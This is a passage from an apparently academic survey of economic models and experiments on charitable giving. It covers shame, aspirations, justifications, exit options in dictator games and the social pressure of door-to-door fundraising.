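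Theories in which people care only about who gets what fit this evidence poorly, because they imply that nobody minds having an option she won't choose. Negative feelings are also a problem for Evren and Minardi's theory as an account of everyone, because it doesn't allow for a person who wants to remove a generous option. If some participants did feel pride, the pure shame model is also incomplete, because it leaves pride out. The result favours models that allow for both pride and shame, such as those of Saito and of Saruya and Yagasaki, but it doesn't establish their particular formulas.

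To tell shame from temptation, researchers have to look at which option people remove from a menu, since both feelings can make people prefer a smaller one. An ashamed person wants to remove the generous option, while a tempted person wants to remove the selfish one. People may also prefer small menus because they dislike making decisions of any kind. Others may prefer large menus because they don't yet know what they will feel like choosing, or because they value freedom for its own sake. Menus on which every option gives the other participant the same amount would help to measure these tastes, since nobody needs to feel ashamed or proud of choosing from them.

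Guilt is a more serious difficulty, and Saito leaves it out of his model. The method assumes that people feel nothing about choosing a menu in private, but someone who chooses {k} to avoid {k, s} may feel guilty. Take the ashamed person in the first table, and suppose that guilt lowers the value of {k} by 5 when she could have chosen a menu with s on it. {k} is then worth 15 to her, while {s} and {k, s} are worth 16 each. She ranks the three menus exactly as the altruist does, and a researcher who trusted the method would conclude that she shares out of kindness.

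Varying whether the recipient will see the second choice helps separate shame from guilt. If guilt about avoiding the request is equally strong in both cases, any extra avoidance when the choice is public comes from shame. This comparison measures the effect of being watched, but still not the total effect of the request on the person's well-being.

In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that choices over menus mismeasure welfare because people's preferences depend on the set they are choosing from. A choice between menus is itself a choice from a set. They propose combining choices with people's own reports of how they feel. Those reports would reveal the guilt in the example above if she admitted to it, but a person who shares money to avoid looking selfish may not tell a researcher that she wished nobody had asked.

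## Aspirations and justifications as limits on selfish choice

Some people hold back from selfish choices even when nobody will learn what they did. They may want to live up to their own idea of what they should do, or they may need a reason they could defend. Theorists have modeled each motive, and neither model requires an observer who infers from a gift what sort of person gave it.

### A bonus for doing what one should

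Feddersen and Sandroni (2009), in *The Foundations of Warm-Glow Theory*, give a person a fixed reward for choosing her aspiration, the option she thinks she should choose. Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013), in *Revealed preferences and aspirations in warm glow theory*, is the published version of this draft. An option x is worth

u(x) + D if x is her aspiration, and u(x) if it is not.

Here u(x) is what the option is worth to her apart from any sense of duty, and D is the bonus. The idea comes from Riker and Ordeshook's 1968 theory of voting, in which people vote in a large election only if the satisfaction of doing their duty exceeds the trouble of going to the polls. The bonus is a kind of warm glow, but unlike Andreoni's, it doesn't grow with the gift, and a person who falls just short of her aspiration gets none of it.

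The draft's example is a donor who wants to give as little as possible but thinks she should give as much as the charity asks. Suppose she loses one unit of value for each dollar she gives, and the bonus is 7.

| Menu | Aspiration | Value of each gift, in order | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {0, 5} | 5 | 0, 2 | 5 |
| {5, 10} | 10 | −5, −3 | 10 |
| {0, 10} | 10 | 0, −3 | 0 |
| {0, 5, 10} | 10 | 0, −5, −3 | 0 |

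The first and last rows show the choice reversal. Adding $10 to the menu moves the bonus from the $5 gift, which costs less than the bonus is worth, to the $10 gift, which costs more. Any bonus between 5 and 10 produces the same four choices.

In this example, the draft describes the donor as willing to give up to $5 more than the minimum, but doesn't put a number on the bonus. In general, each option has a tolerance threshold, which is the worst option she would accept for the sake of her aspiration when that option is her favourite of those available. For this donor, the threshold is $5 when she could give nothing and $10 when the least she can give is $5. A better favourite never makes her more tolerant, so a gift that is too expensive when the least she can give is $5 is also too expensive when she could give nothing. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that thresholds of this kind allow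 exactly the same choices as a fixed bonus.

The reversal would still occur if the bonus were less strict. Feddersen and Sandroni also sketch a general model in which people can earn part of the bonus by partly meeting their aspiration. Suppose the bonus is proportional, so that a donor who aspires to give $10 but gives $5 earns 3.5. That is still less than the gift costs, and she still refuses when all three options are available. But when she must choose from {5, 10}, she now gives $5, because it is worth −1.5 to her and $10 is worth −3. A fundraiser that sets a minimum gift could therefore test whether people give themselves partial credit for giving less than they aspire to.

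The model produces the reversal more directly than the others because it assumes that a small gift loses its moral appeal when a larger one is available, which the others have to derive. Its predictions therefore depend heavily on what the donor aspires to give. If she aspires to give whatever the charity asks for, a request for $10,000 will stop her giving $5, even though nobody expects her to pay it. In the signalling account, a gift that nobody makes has no effect. A donor who aspires to give whatever the charity asks for within reason would also ignore the $10,000 request, but then someone has to decide what counts as reasonable.

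The bonus also makes people more principled when their decision is less likely to count. Suppose the donor can pledge $10 or nothing, and the charity will collect the pledge with probability p. The pledge costs her 10p on average, but she gets the whole bonus of 7 for making it, so she pledges whenever p is below 0.7. Cherepanov and colleagues cite a voting experiment in which people could behave like this, supporting the moral option when their own vote was unlikely to decide the outcome, even though they would have chosen the profitable option if the decision were theirs alone. Expected utility theory can't explain that pattern. A concern for image also could, since voting for the moral option looks good and has little expected cost when the vote probably won't matter.

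### What would refute the bonus model

If researchers could attribute any aspirations to people, the model would fit every possible set of choices, because they could assume that each person aspired to whatever she chose. The model is testable only if researchers can observe aspirations or restrict them.

Feddersen and Sandroni suggest asking people what they would choose and comparing their answers with what they do. Voting records allow such a comparison after the event. In a 1982 study by Sigelman, about 13 percent of survey respondents said they had voted when the records showed they hadn't, and about 1 percent said they hadn't voted when the records showed they had. If the answers reveal aspirations, then 13 out of every 14 people whose answers and actions differed thought they should vote but preferred to stay at home. But some of the 13 percent may have had no such aspiration and only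 wanted to impress the interviewer, and a survey can't easily distinguish them from people who thought they should vote.

Suppose researchers do know a person's aspirations, and that these follow one fixed ranking of what she should do. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that her choices then fit the model if and only if they satisfy two axioms:

- **Limited WARP.** Her choices satisfy WARP across all the menus on which she doesn't do as she aspires. On those menus she simply takes what she likes best.
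- **Warm glow axiom.** Suppose she aspires to z but chooses x. On any other menu that contains x, she must again fall short of her aspiration if it is z, or if it is something she has directly revealed to be worse than z.

The second axiom in the draft covers only menus with the same aspiration, while the published version also covers menus with a worse one. Either version can be tested on the donor in the table, who aspires to give $10 from the full menu but gives nothing. Under both, she must also give nothing when her only options are nothing and $10.

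A single refusal can tell us a lot about what she likes. When she could give $5 or $10, she gave $10, so she prefers giving $10 with the bonus to giving $5. When she could give nothing or $10, she gave nothing, so she prefers giving nothing to giving $10 with the bonus, and therefore also to giving $5. Similar reasoning shows that she prefers giving $5 to giving $10, which completes her ranking. If she had always done as she aspired, we could not have learned her preferences from her choices, because duty alone could explain them all.

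Even when researchers can't observe a person's aspirations, if they assume that those aspirations follow a fixed ranking, the model implies that an option she rejects on each of several menus can't be her choice from the combined menu. For example, a graduate who would send $10 if the letter asked only for $10, and $100 if it asked only for $100, can't send nothing when the letter suggests both. Cherepanov and colleagues left open what else the model rules out in this case.

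The assumption of a fixed ranking excludes some reasonable people. Someone who thinks she should give the middle of any three amounts would aspire to $5 from {0, 5, 10}, but might aspire to $10 from {5, 10}. No fixed ranking can describe these aspirations, because whether she puts $5 above $10 depends on whether $0 is also available.

### Choosing only what one could defend

Ridout's model replaces the bonus with a need for justification. The person's true preference ranks the options by how much she likes them. She also has justifications, which are rankings she thinks a good and reasonable person might hold. She can defend an option if at least one justification ranks it first on the menu, and she chooses her favourite among the options she can defend. The justification need not match her own preference, and she can use different ones for different menus.

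Ridout's 2021 revision illustrates this with someone who doesn't care much about a charity but wants to avoid appearing selfish. There are three options:

- a 50 percent chance of $10 for herself
- $6 for the charity for certain
- a 25 percent chance of $24 for the charity

She can choose her own lottery over the certain $6, because a person who enjoys risk might do so, and over the charity's lottery, because a cautious person might. When all three options are available, neither excuse works, because someone who enjoys risk would choose the charity's lottery and someone cautious would choose the certain $6. She may therefore have to choose one of the donations. The example assumes that nobody would accept a more convenient attitude, such as enjoying risk with sums up to $10 and disliking it with larger ones.

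The main axiom is the irrelevance of unjustifiable alternatives. If she would like to choose an option from a menu but doesn't, then in the model every justification must rank something else on the menu above it. This remains true however many options are added to the menu, so removing the unjustifiable one can't change her choice. For instance, if she chose the certain $6 from the three options above, she must also choose it when her own lottery is removed. When a researcher knows her true preference and she always chooses a single option, the model fits her behaviour if and only if this axiom holds.

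Researchers rarely know the decision maker's true preference, but they can often infer it from her choices. When there are three options and her choices violate WARP, the option she chooses from all three is her second favourite, and her favourite is the one she picks over it when only those two are available. In the charity example, she picks her own lottery over the certain $6 but chooses the $6 from the full menu, so she must like her own lottery best.

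Larger sets of choices can fit several true preferences. Even consistent choices could come from someone who secretly wants the opposite of everything she does and has only one justification. Ridout proposes selecting the preference that explains as much of her behaviour as possible by what she wants, and proves that exactly one such preference exists whenever the model fits. According to an August 2021 abstract, identification is partial in general but full when Ridout allows for lotteries and differences between people.

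### The empty room and the disabled stranger

Snyder and colleagues published the best-known evidence for this kind of behaviour in 1979. In their experiment, participants chose between two rooms in which to watch a film, one empty and the other with a person in a wheelchair sitting in it. Participants tended to join the disabled person when both rooms showed the same film, but tended to choose the empty room when the films were different.

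Suppose a participant likes film 1 alone best, then film 2 alone, then film 1 with the stranger. She thinks a good person would never watch film 1 alone when she could watch it with the stranger, so she joins him when both rooms are showing film 1. If the empty room is showing film 2, she can leave him on his own by claiming to be keen on film 2, even though she prefers film 1.

Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013), in *Rationalization*, had already modelled this behaviour with fewer restrictions. In their model, a person also chooses what she likes best among the options she can defend. A defence can be any set of pairwise comparisons that puts the chosen option above each of the others on the menu, even if those comparisons don't form a complete ranking.

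This freedom makes it hard to establish that anyone wanted to avoid the stranger. Someone might pick film 1 alone over film 2 alone, but pick film 2 alone when all three options are available. She might like film 1 with the stranger best, then film 1 alone, then film 2 alone. She would make the same choices as the first participant if, for some reason, she couldn't defend sitting with the stranger whenever she could watch film 2 alone.

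Ridout's model rules this out because justifications are complete rankings. If she can't defend sitting with the stranger over film 2 alone, then every justification ranks film 2 alone higher. But she can defend film 1 alone over film 2 alone, so some justification ranks film 1 alone above both of the other options. She can therefore defend film 1 alone when all three are available, and she prefers it to film 2 alone, so she would never choose film 2 alone from the three.

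*Rationalization* reaches the same conclusion by assuming that people can defend watching film 1 with a disabled person instead of film 2 alone. This assumption seems safe, since hardly anyone would need an excuse for that choice.

In both models, however, the inference depends on how people would choose among all three options, and nobody in the experiment made that choice because each participant had only two rooms to choose from. If people had picked film 1 with the stranger when all three options were available, Ridout's rule would imply that they liked film 1 better with him than without him.

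There is also a duller explanation, which Ridout credits Tom Cunningham with pointing out. The choices came from different people, and a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking and nobody needs an excuse could have produced them. Suppose the participants fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Film 1 alone | Film 2 alone | Film 1 with the stranger |
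| B | Film 2 alone | Film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 alone |
| C | Film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 alone | Film 2 alone |

When both rooms show film 1, groups B and C join the stranger, so two-thirds of people sit with him. When the empty room shows film 2, groups A and B go there, so two-thirds leave him alone. The experiment is suggestive, but it isn't good evidence that particular people were looking for excuses.

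### Risk as an excuse

In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) avoided this problem by having the same people make all the choices. People give less when a donation might achieve nothing, which could be a sensible response to risk. Exley's experiment tested whether they also use the risk as an excuse.

One hundred Stanford undergraduates completed 30 lists of choices. They received at least $20, plus the outcome of one randomly selected choice, and all their decisions were anonymous. The first list established the amount, $X, that each student considered as good for the American Red Cross to receive as $10 for herself. The later lists included lotteries that paid the student $10 and lotteries that paid the Red Cross $X. Each lottery had a 5 to 95 percent chance of paying out, and otherwise paid nothing. Each student compared both kinds of lottery with guaranteed amounts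 for herself and for the Red Cross.

Some of these comparisons left no room for excuses. A student who chose between a lottery and a guaranteed amount, both for the Red Cross, couldn't keep anything either way. In these cases, students treated the two kinds of lottery almost identically. A 50 percent risk of getting nothing reduced the value of each by about half.

When students chose between money for themselves and money for the Red Cross, the same 50 percent risk cut the value of the Red Cross lottery by 60 percent and the value of their own lottery by only 40 percent. Even a 5 percent chance that the Red Cross would get nothing reduced its lottery's value by 32 percent when the alternative was money for the student, compared with 8 percent when the alternative was a certain donation.

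No single attitude to risk explains this, even if people feel differently about risks to themselves and risks to a charity, because the value of the same lottery depends on what the student would get by turning it down. The justification model can explain it. Suppose a student would secretly accept $7.20 for herself instead of $X for the Red Cross, but can't defend taking less than $10. With no risk, she leaves the money to the Red Cross unless she can have at least $10. Once there is a small risk, she can follow her true preference by posing as extremely cautious. If that preference is neutral towards risk, she will give up a 95 percent chance of $X for the Red Cross in return for $6.84, and a 50 percent chance for $3.60. The averages in the experiment were about $6.80 and $4.

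Two further results support the idea that people use risk as an excuse to be selfish. Students who were more selfish when there was no risk were more likely to exploit risk when there was some. Those who exploited it were more likely, in a separate task, to avoid finding out whether their choice would hurt someone else. Exley found the same use of risk in another study, where the money went to a fellow participant instead of a charity.

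Ambiguity, where people don't know the probabilities, also works as an excuse. A later experiment by Villeval and coauthors found that people exploited it about as much as they exploited known risks. In an experiment by Haisley and Weber that Ridout describes, people kept more for themselves when the other person's prize depended on ambiguous odds than when it depended on known ones. But those who had just chosen between the two kinds of odds, and had shown that they disliked ambiguity, tended not to do this, since they could hardly use a liking for ambiguity as an excuse. A bonus for acting as one aspires doesn't explain these results by itself, because the model leaves open why a slight risk or a previous answer should change what a person thinks she ought to do.

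### Whether a need for justification causes the reversal

The justification model can produce the choice reversal, but only for a donor who wants to make the small gift. In Ridout's version, the donor likes the small gift best, then giving nothing, then the large gift. She recognises two justifications: that of a generous person, who would rank the gifts from largest to smallest, and that of someone with principled doubts about the university, perhaps about how it spends its money, who would rank them from smallest to largest.

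If the letter asks only for $10, she can justify either choice, and she sends the $10. If it also suggests $100, the generous person would send $100 and the doubter would send nothing, so she can't justify sending $10. She prefers giving nothing to giving $100, so she gives nothing and passes herself off as a doubter.

*Rationalization* has an everyday example with the same structure. Someone goes to a film when her only alternative is to stay at work, but stays at work when she could also visit a relative in hospital. Pressing work would excuse her from both the film and the visit, but she has no excuse for choosing the film over the visit. It is easier to believe that she wants to see the film than that the graduate wants to send $10, though a warm glow or some sympathy for the university could be enough to motivate the donation.

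The informal explanation of the reversal was about a different person, who doesn't want to give at all but likes looking generous when it is cheap. The justification model can't explain his behavior. If he has no justification for giving nothing when he could give $10, adding $100 to the letter won't give him one, and he will never refuse. If he does have one, he will refuse the short letter as well. Ridout concedes this and attributes it to the model's order of priorities, in which people first rule out what they can't justify, however much they would prefer it, and then choose what they like best from the rest.

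In the 2020 paper, pressure can also reduce the number of acceptable justifications, for example when someone has to announce a choice to ethically minded peers. Suppose pressure stops the graduate from posing as a doubter. Only the generous ranking is left, so she has to send $100, and she would have to send $1,000 if the letter asked for it. A person who weighed her image against her money would refuse if the letter asked for enough.

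The two models therefore imply opposite preferences for the same donor. Suppose she gives $5 from {0, 5}, $10 from {5, 10}, and nothing from either {0, 10} or {0, 5, 10}. Under the bonus model, she likes giving nothing best and gives $5 out of duty. Under Ridout's rule, she likes giving $5 best, because she picks it over nothing when those are the only two options, and giving nothing second best. To match her choice from {5, 10}, the justification model also needs a doubter who would rather give $10 than $5, which is a slightly odd preference for a doubter.

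Choices made under less moral pressure could distinguish the justification model from the bonus model. Ridout suggests using anonymous choices or choices carried out by an agent, and cites a 2010 experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people made blatantly selfish decisions through agents. If the pressure disappeared, the donor in the justification model would give $5 from the full menu, while the donor in the bonus model would give nothing even when asked only for $5. Anonymity alone may not remove the pressure, since Exley's students made excuses even though their choices were anonymous.

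A third letter that asked only for $100 would test both the justification model and the bonus model with a fixed ranking of aspirations. Neither allows someone to send $10 when a letter suggests only $10, and $100 when it suggests only $100, but nothing when it suggests both. Cherepanov and colleagues' theory in *Rationalization* allows this pattern, as it allows any pattern of choices from three options, so testing it requires larger menus. The theory implies, for example, that someone who picks x over y, and also picks x from a large menu, can't pick y from a menu of intermediate size that contains both.

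Their article ends with a similar case, in which a man leaves a shop without buying either of two encyclopedias, though he would have bought either one if the shop had shown him only that one. Ridout doesn't think excluding such cases loses much, because the man seems more likely to fear regretting his choice than to lack an excuse for it. A donor who can't decide between two amounts might put the letter aside for the same reason. Anyone who saw only her replies to the short and long letters would take her behaviour for the reversal.

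### When people could also take the charity's money

The selfish options on a menu can also change, as they did when List let dictators take money. Ferguson and Flynn (2016), in *Moral relativism as a disconnect between behavioural and experienced warm glow*, tested how such changes affect both what people give and how they feel about it. In their experiment, gifts did not benefit the charity, so the main reason to give was the act of giving itself.

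At the University of Nottingham, 74 people each chose a charity from a list and received £2 to keep or donate, on top of a £3 fee for turning up. The experimenters set aside another £2 for the charity. They withdrew 20p of this for every 20p a participant gave, so the charity would get exactly £2 however much the participant gave. Half of the participants could only give. The other half could also take some or all of the £2 set aside, which would leave the charity with less. Everyone divided the coins between two envelopes in private.

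| | Could only give | Could give or take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave something | 54% | 27% |
| Gave nothing and took nothing | 46% | 70% |
| Took something | – | 3% |
| Average gift | 54p | 24p |

The 3 percent is one person, who took £1, and the average in the last column counts this as a negative gift. The rise in the share who gave nothing is statistically significant and violates Regularity, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 37 people.

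The participants then rated how far three statements explained their decision, such as that it had made them feel good about themselves. Within each group, those who gave more reported a stronger warm glow. But people who could take money gave less and still reported more warm glow, with ratings that totaled 12.3 out of 21 on average, compared with 10.6 for those who could only give. That difference could be due to chance, but the difference between people who gave the same amount is clearer. Among those who gave nothing, the estimated total was 3.7 points higher for those who could have taken money.

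Neither model fits these results well. If aspirations follow a fixed ranking, a new option in the bonus model can make someone switch between two old ones only if it becomes her aspiration. Few people think they should take money from a charity, so that option would rarely become an aspiration. If the chance to take had made doing the right thing too expensive, people should have taken the money instead of neither giving nor taking. In the justification model, no good and reasonable person would rank the new options first, so every old justification remains as good as before. The new options should therefore make no difference to anyone who doesn't choose them.

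The results fit Evren and Minardi's theory better, because leaving the charity's money alone already counts as a sacrifice in that theory. Ferguson and Flynn similarly propose that people judge a choice by its position in the range of available options. Giving nothing is the worst option when people can only give, but it is halfway up the range when they can also take £2.

Ferguson and Flynn's scale could also produce the choice reversal, although they did not add larger gifts to the menu. A $10 gift is at the top of the range when the letter asks only for $10, but only a tenth of the way up when it also suggests $100. If reaching the top is worth $20 to the graduate, and lower positions are worth proportionately less, the $10 gift is worth $20 to her in the first case and $2 in the second, so she would give only in the first.

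The scale does not explain why 26 of the 37 people stopped at zero when they could take money. Zero was no longer at the end of the range, so someone trading money smoothly against a sense of virtue would have had no particular reason to stop there. Many of them probably had a separate objection to taking money from a charity, whatever the other options were.

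## What people pay to avoid being asked or seen

Some accounts of giving imply that people will pay to avoid a choice, and others imply that they never will. Suppose a dictator with $10 to divide can leave with $9 instead. If she leaves, the recipient gets nothing and never learns there was money to divide.

Neither selfishness nor altruism is a reason to leave, just as neither is a reason to cross the road to avoid a beggar. She could stay and keep the $10, or keep $9 and give the recipient a dollar. Warm glow and pride are reasons to stay, since a person who leaves has no chance to be generous. She has no reason to leave under the bonus model either, because a dictator who falls short of her aspiration misses the bonus but suffers no penalty. The game is therefore always worth at least $10 to her.

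In the justification model, a person can leave the game only if she can defend leaving. It is hard to imagine a good and reasonable person who would rather keep $9 and give a stranger nothing than keep $9 and give the stranger $1. So the model can explain her exit only if she feels no need to defend the decision not to play.

A player will give up a dollar to leave the game if signalling or shame motivates her strongly enough. If she leaves, the recipient never hears of the game and has no reason to think badly of her, and nobody sees her fall short of the best option. But if the recipient would never learn of the game even when she plays, she has nothing to escape and should stay.

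| Motive | Pays to leave when the recipient would learn of the game | Pays to leave when the recipient would never learn of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money, altruism, warm glow or pride | no | no |
| Bonus for meeting an aspiration | no | no |
| Signalling or shame | if strong enough | no |
| Private guilt about keeping the money | if strong enough | if strong enough |
| Dislike of deciding | if strong enough | if strong enough |

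Signalling and shame can also have different implications when other people see her leave. In a signalling model, walking away from a request is evidence about her character, so a visible exit is worth less to her than a secret one. In Dillenberger and Sadowski's model, nobody sees her choose a menu, so the model doesn't cover this case.

### Nine dollars to leave a ten-dollar game

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, offered this exit to students at Carnegie Mellon University. In the first study, 40 dictators each decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous recipient. Then, before the recipients heard about the game, the experimenters gave the dictators a surprise option to take $9 and leave the game. Taking it did not let them leave the session any sooner.

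Eleven of the 40 dictators left, as did 9 of 21 in a repeat of the study, or about a third overall. Of the 43 who had planned to give something, 17 left and gave nothing. Three of the 18 who had planned to keep everything also left, so they paid a dollar to stop a stranger from finding out.

Another 24 dictators played a private version. Any money they gave came with a note that thanked the recipient for their time and described the money as an additional payment, so recipients didn't know anyone had made a choice. Only one of these dictators left. The experimenters had offered the same exit in the same way, so people in the other version probably weren't leaving just because they could, or because they disliked having to decide. Guilt that doesn't depend on what the recipient knows can't explain the difference either.

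The samples are small, but the gap between 9 of 21 and 1 of 24 is too large to attribute to chance. It is also hard to explain with the justification model. Exley's students made excuses in private, so a need for excuses should have led some dictators to leave the private game too.

Dana and colleagues explain the exits by a wish to meet other people's expectations. In their formula, a dictator's utility is the money she keeps, minus *a* times the amount by which her gift falls short of what she thinks the recipient expects. Suppose she thinks the recipient expects $5. If *a* is 0.5, she keeps all $10, which is worth $7.50 to her after the discomfort. If *a* is 1.5, she gives $5 and keeps $5. In both cases she would rather leave with $9, because a recipient who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. With the same $5 expectation, any dictator whose *a* is above 0.2 leaves.

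This formula fits those who left better than those who stayed. It predicts that a dictator gives only if a is above 1, so everyone who plans to give should leave instead, but 26 of the 43 who planned to give stayed and gave. Most of them presumably liked giving or thought it right. The experiment also can't show whether those who left disliked disappointing the recipient or disliked looking selfish, since leaving avoids both.

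People had behaved similarly in a less artificial setting. In a 1973 experiment by Gaertner that Dana and colleagues describe, a man whose voice suggested that he was African American phoned white liberals and conservatives. He pretended that he had dialled the wrong number with his last coin, and asked them to call a tow truck. The liberals were more likely than the conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he asked. Gaertner concluded that the liberals were worried about looking racist.

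### Who leaves, and for how little

Offering dictators $9 to leave a $10 game shows only which of them would give up a dollar to avoid it. In *Is generosity involuntary?*, Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007) asked each dictator for the lowest payment she would accept to leave the game. A random draw set the payment, and she left if it was at least as high as the price she had named, which gave her a reason to name her true price. A selfish person should ask for the whole endowment, and someone who enjoys giving should ask for more. The average price was 82 percent of the endowment, and only 36 percent of the dictators named a price that fits either selfishness or a concern for the recipient's income.

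*Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences* (Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, 2006) reanalysed these data. The participants were 119 students in Stockholm, who each had 100 kronor to divide. About 63 percent would have accepted 90 kronor to leave, and a third would have accepted 50.

Thirty students would have accepted 50 kronor to leave the game, but not 40. The reported averages imply that they gave about 30 kronor each when they played and kept about 70. If giving had fully relieved the pressure on them, they should have asked for at least 70 to leave. Their low prices suggest that people can feel bad even after giving, like the dictator in Dillenberger and Sadowski's example who gives $4 but could have given $5. Some students may also have misunderstood the pricing procedure, which is harder to follow than a simple offer of $9.

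Lazear and colleagues' experiments show that some people who would otherwise share money will leave if they can. In the first experiment, 83 students in Barcelona and Berkeley had to divide ten euros or dollars, while another 85 could either do that or take the full ten and go. The share who gave anything fell from about 65 percent to 32 percent. The average gift, counting those who left as giving nothing, fell from €1.87 to €0.58 in Barcelona and from $2.00 to $1.21 in Berkeley. Leaving was free, so a selfish person had no reason to prefer either choice, but the drop in the share of givers must come from people who would otherwise have shared.

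A later experiment in Pittsburgh put 94 dictators in both situations in turn. When they had to play, 74 percent gave something, compared with 30 percent when they could take $10 and leave instead. Lazear and colleagues call people who gave both times willing sharers, and people who gave only when they had to play reluctant sharers.

| Type | Share of dictators | Average gift when they had to play |
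| --- | --- | --- |
| Willing sharers | 29% | $4.46 |
| Reluctant sharers | 41% | $3.10 |
| Never gave | 23% | nothing |

The remaining few fitted none of these descriptions. So the people who left to avoid giving were in the middle of the range of generosity, as Saito's model predicts.

The experimenters then raised the amount to divide while keeping the payment for leaving at $10. The more reluctant sharers had given earlier, the larger the amount needed to bring them back. In one group, which had to hand recipients their payment slips in person, a tenth still stayed out when the game was worth $16. An extra dollar to divide brought more people into the game but lowered the average gift among those who played from $2.88 to $2.22.

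In another experiment, leaving paid $11 and playing only $10, so people had to give up a dollar for the chance to share. Evidently some people will pay to be asked, though only 12 of 54 did. Those 12 gave $3.50 on average, compared with $2.21 among people who had to play.

People don't always want to hide a refusal. In one version of the game, the recipient first decided whether to share $2 with the future dictator. Sharing made dictators more generous, though many still left when they could. When the recipient had kept the $2, a fifth of dictators chose to play and then gave nothing. They could have taken the same $10 by leaving quietly, so they seem to have wanted the recipient to know. Only 3 percent did this when the recipient had shared. A dictator who feels ashamed to be selfish towards a stranger may feel no shame towards someone who has just been selfish to her.

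### A flyer on the door

In the laboratory, most people had not expected to be dictators and had only seconds to think about opting out. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, studied the question in the wealthy suburbs of Chicago. Between April and October 2008, their solicitors visited 7,668 homes for one of two charities, a well-liked local children's hospital or an unfamiliar hazard research centre in North Carolina.

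Solicitors visited 3,166 households without warning. Another 3,432 households found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. For 1,070 more, the flyer included a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and solicitors skipped the households that ticked it. The flyers should lead people who enjoy giving to make sure they are home, and people who give under pressure to try to be out.

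The changes below compare households after adjusting for differences between days, towns and solicitors:

| Share of all households | No flyer | Change with flyer | Change with flyer and box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened the door | 40.9% | −3.9 points | −9.7 points |
| Gave anything | 6.3% | −0.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Gave $10 or less | 4.1% | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
| Gave more than $10 | 2.2% | +0.2 points | no change |

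Fewer people answered the door after getting the plain flyer, but giving did not fall. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that this is because some willing givers stayed home for the visit, even as some reluctant ones went out. When the flyer included an opt-out box, which made it very easy to avoid being asked, giving fell by nearly a third. Almost all of the lost gifts were small.

The evidence for a fall in giving is weaker than the evidence for a fall in door-opening. For the hospital, the raw share of givers was higher with the box than without a flyer. The share is lower only after the adjustment, and even then the difference could be due to chance. The adjustment is reasonable because the team did not run every version in every period. The fall is statistically significant only when the two charities are combined.

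Only one of the 7,668 households gave by post or online, which people could have done if they liked the charity but didn't want to talk to a stranger on the doorstep. This suggests that few of the people who stayed away had wanted to give, although the inconvenience of posting a cheque may have deterred some who did.

DellaVigna and colleagues also think that signalling fits their results less well than social pressure, because about a tenth of households ticked the opt-out box, where the solicitor and perhaps the neighbours could see it. A defender of signalling could reply that a ticked box may mean only that the baby is asleep, so the solicitor learns much less from it than from a refusal in person. The ticked boxes therefore count against a theory in which any visible avoidance ruins a person's image, but not against signalling in general.

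### Putting a price on saying no

To express the pressure in dollars, the team needed to know how much money it takes to bring someone to the door. They ran a parallel experiment with 11,900 households, asking people to complete a survey. They varied the payment from nothing to $10, the length from five to ten minutes, and whether a flyer announced the visit. The households' responses show how much effort people will make to be home, or to be away, for a given gain or loss.

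In their model, the discomfort is greatest for someone who gives nothing and falls steadily as the gift rises, reaching zero at $10. They estimate the cost of refusing at about $3.80 for the hospital and $1.40 for the research centre. People feel more pressure from the better-liked charity, presumably because it is harder to say no to sick children.

If refusing causes $3.80 worth of discomfort, each dollar given relieves 38 cents' worth. Someone who gets nothing else out of giving will therefore refuse and put up with the discomfort. Someone who gets 80 cents' worth of satisfaction from each dollar, up to $10, also gives nothing if nobody asks, because the satisfaction is worth less than the dollar. When someone asks at her door, each dollar brings her 80 cents of satisfaction and 38 cents of relief, so she gives $10. She ends up $2 worse off than if nobody had called. Pressure of this size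 therefore works on people who are already somewhat sympathetic to the cause.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit, and that the average visit left a household worse off by $1.10 for the hospital and 44 cents for the research centre. Most of this harm falls on people who gave nothing. When the hospital's fundraisers came unannounced, about 34 percent of households opened the door and refused to give. At $3.80 per refusal, the loss comes to about $1.30 per household contacted, which is more than the overall average of $1.10. The satisfaction of willing donors accounts for part of the difference.

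These estimates are for one kind of appeal. In a summary published by Oxford University Press (2012), the team expected the results to extend to phone-a-thons, charity auctions and other high-pressure methods, but to explain less about appeals by mail. A graduate can throw away a fundraising letter unopened with nobody watching, so the cost of refusing at the door is a poor guide to how much pressure the letter creates.

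### Why asking works only when avoiding is costly

If people can foresee a request and avoid it without effort or expense, a charity should raise no money from pressure. *"Giving" in to social pressure* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) builds a model around this idea. Donors care about their own spending and the total the charity raises. A donor asked in person also loses utility for each dollar her gift falls below a social norm, such as a suggested amount.

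Avoidance limits how much a fundraiser can raise. If the woman who loses $2 by being at home can tick a box at no cost, she ticks it and the charity gets nothing. If she can escape only by going out for an hour, which she would pay $3 to avoid, she stays in and gives $10, because going out would cost her more than the $2 she loses by staying. This is roughly what happened in Chicago, where the plain flyer had no clear effect on giving but the box reduced it.

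In the model, social pressure leads people who would have given less than the norm to give more, and people who would have given more than the norm to give less, because they can now rely on others' gifts. Gifts bunch around the norm, but the total still rises. If everyone has the same tastes, the pressure leaves the poorest donors worse off and the richest better off, since the charity is better funded and other people contribute a larger share of the money.

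In the model, social pressure can also reverse a standard result about redistribution. Without pressure, moving income from people who give to people who don't reduces total giving, because the non-givers keep the money. With enough pressure, the same transfer can increase total giving, because it helps more people meet the norm.

In Name-Correa and Yildirim's model, all giving in very large populations comes from the social motive. A donor who cares only about the total gives nothing, because her own gift would barely change it. The result depends on the model leaving out any separate warm glow, so it doesn't establish that people give to large charities to look generous.

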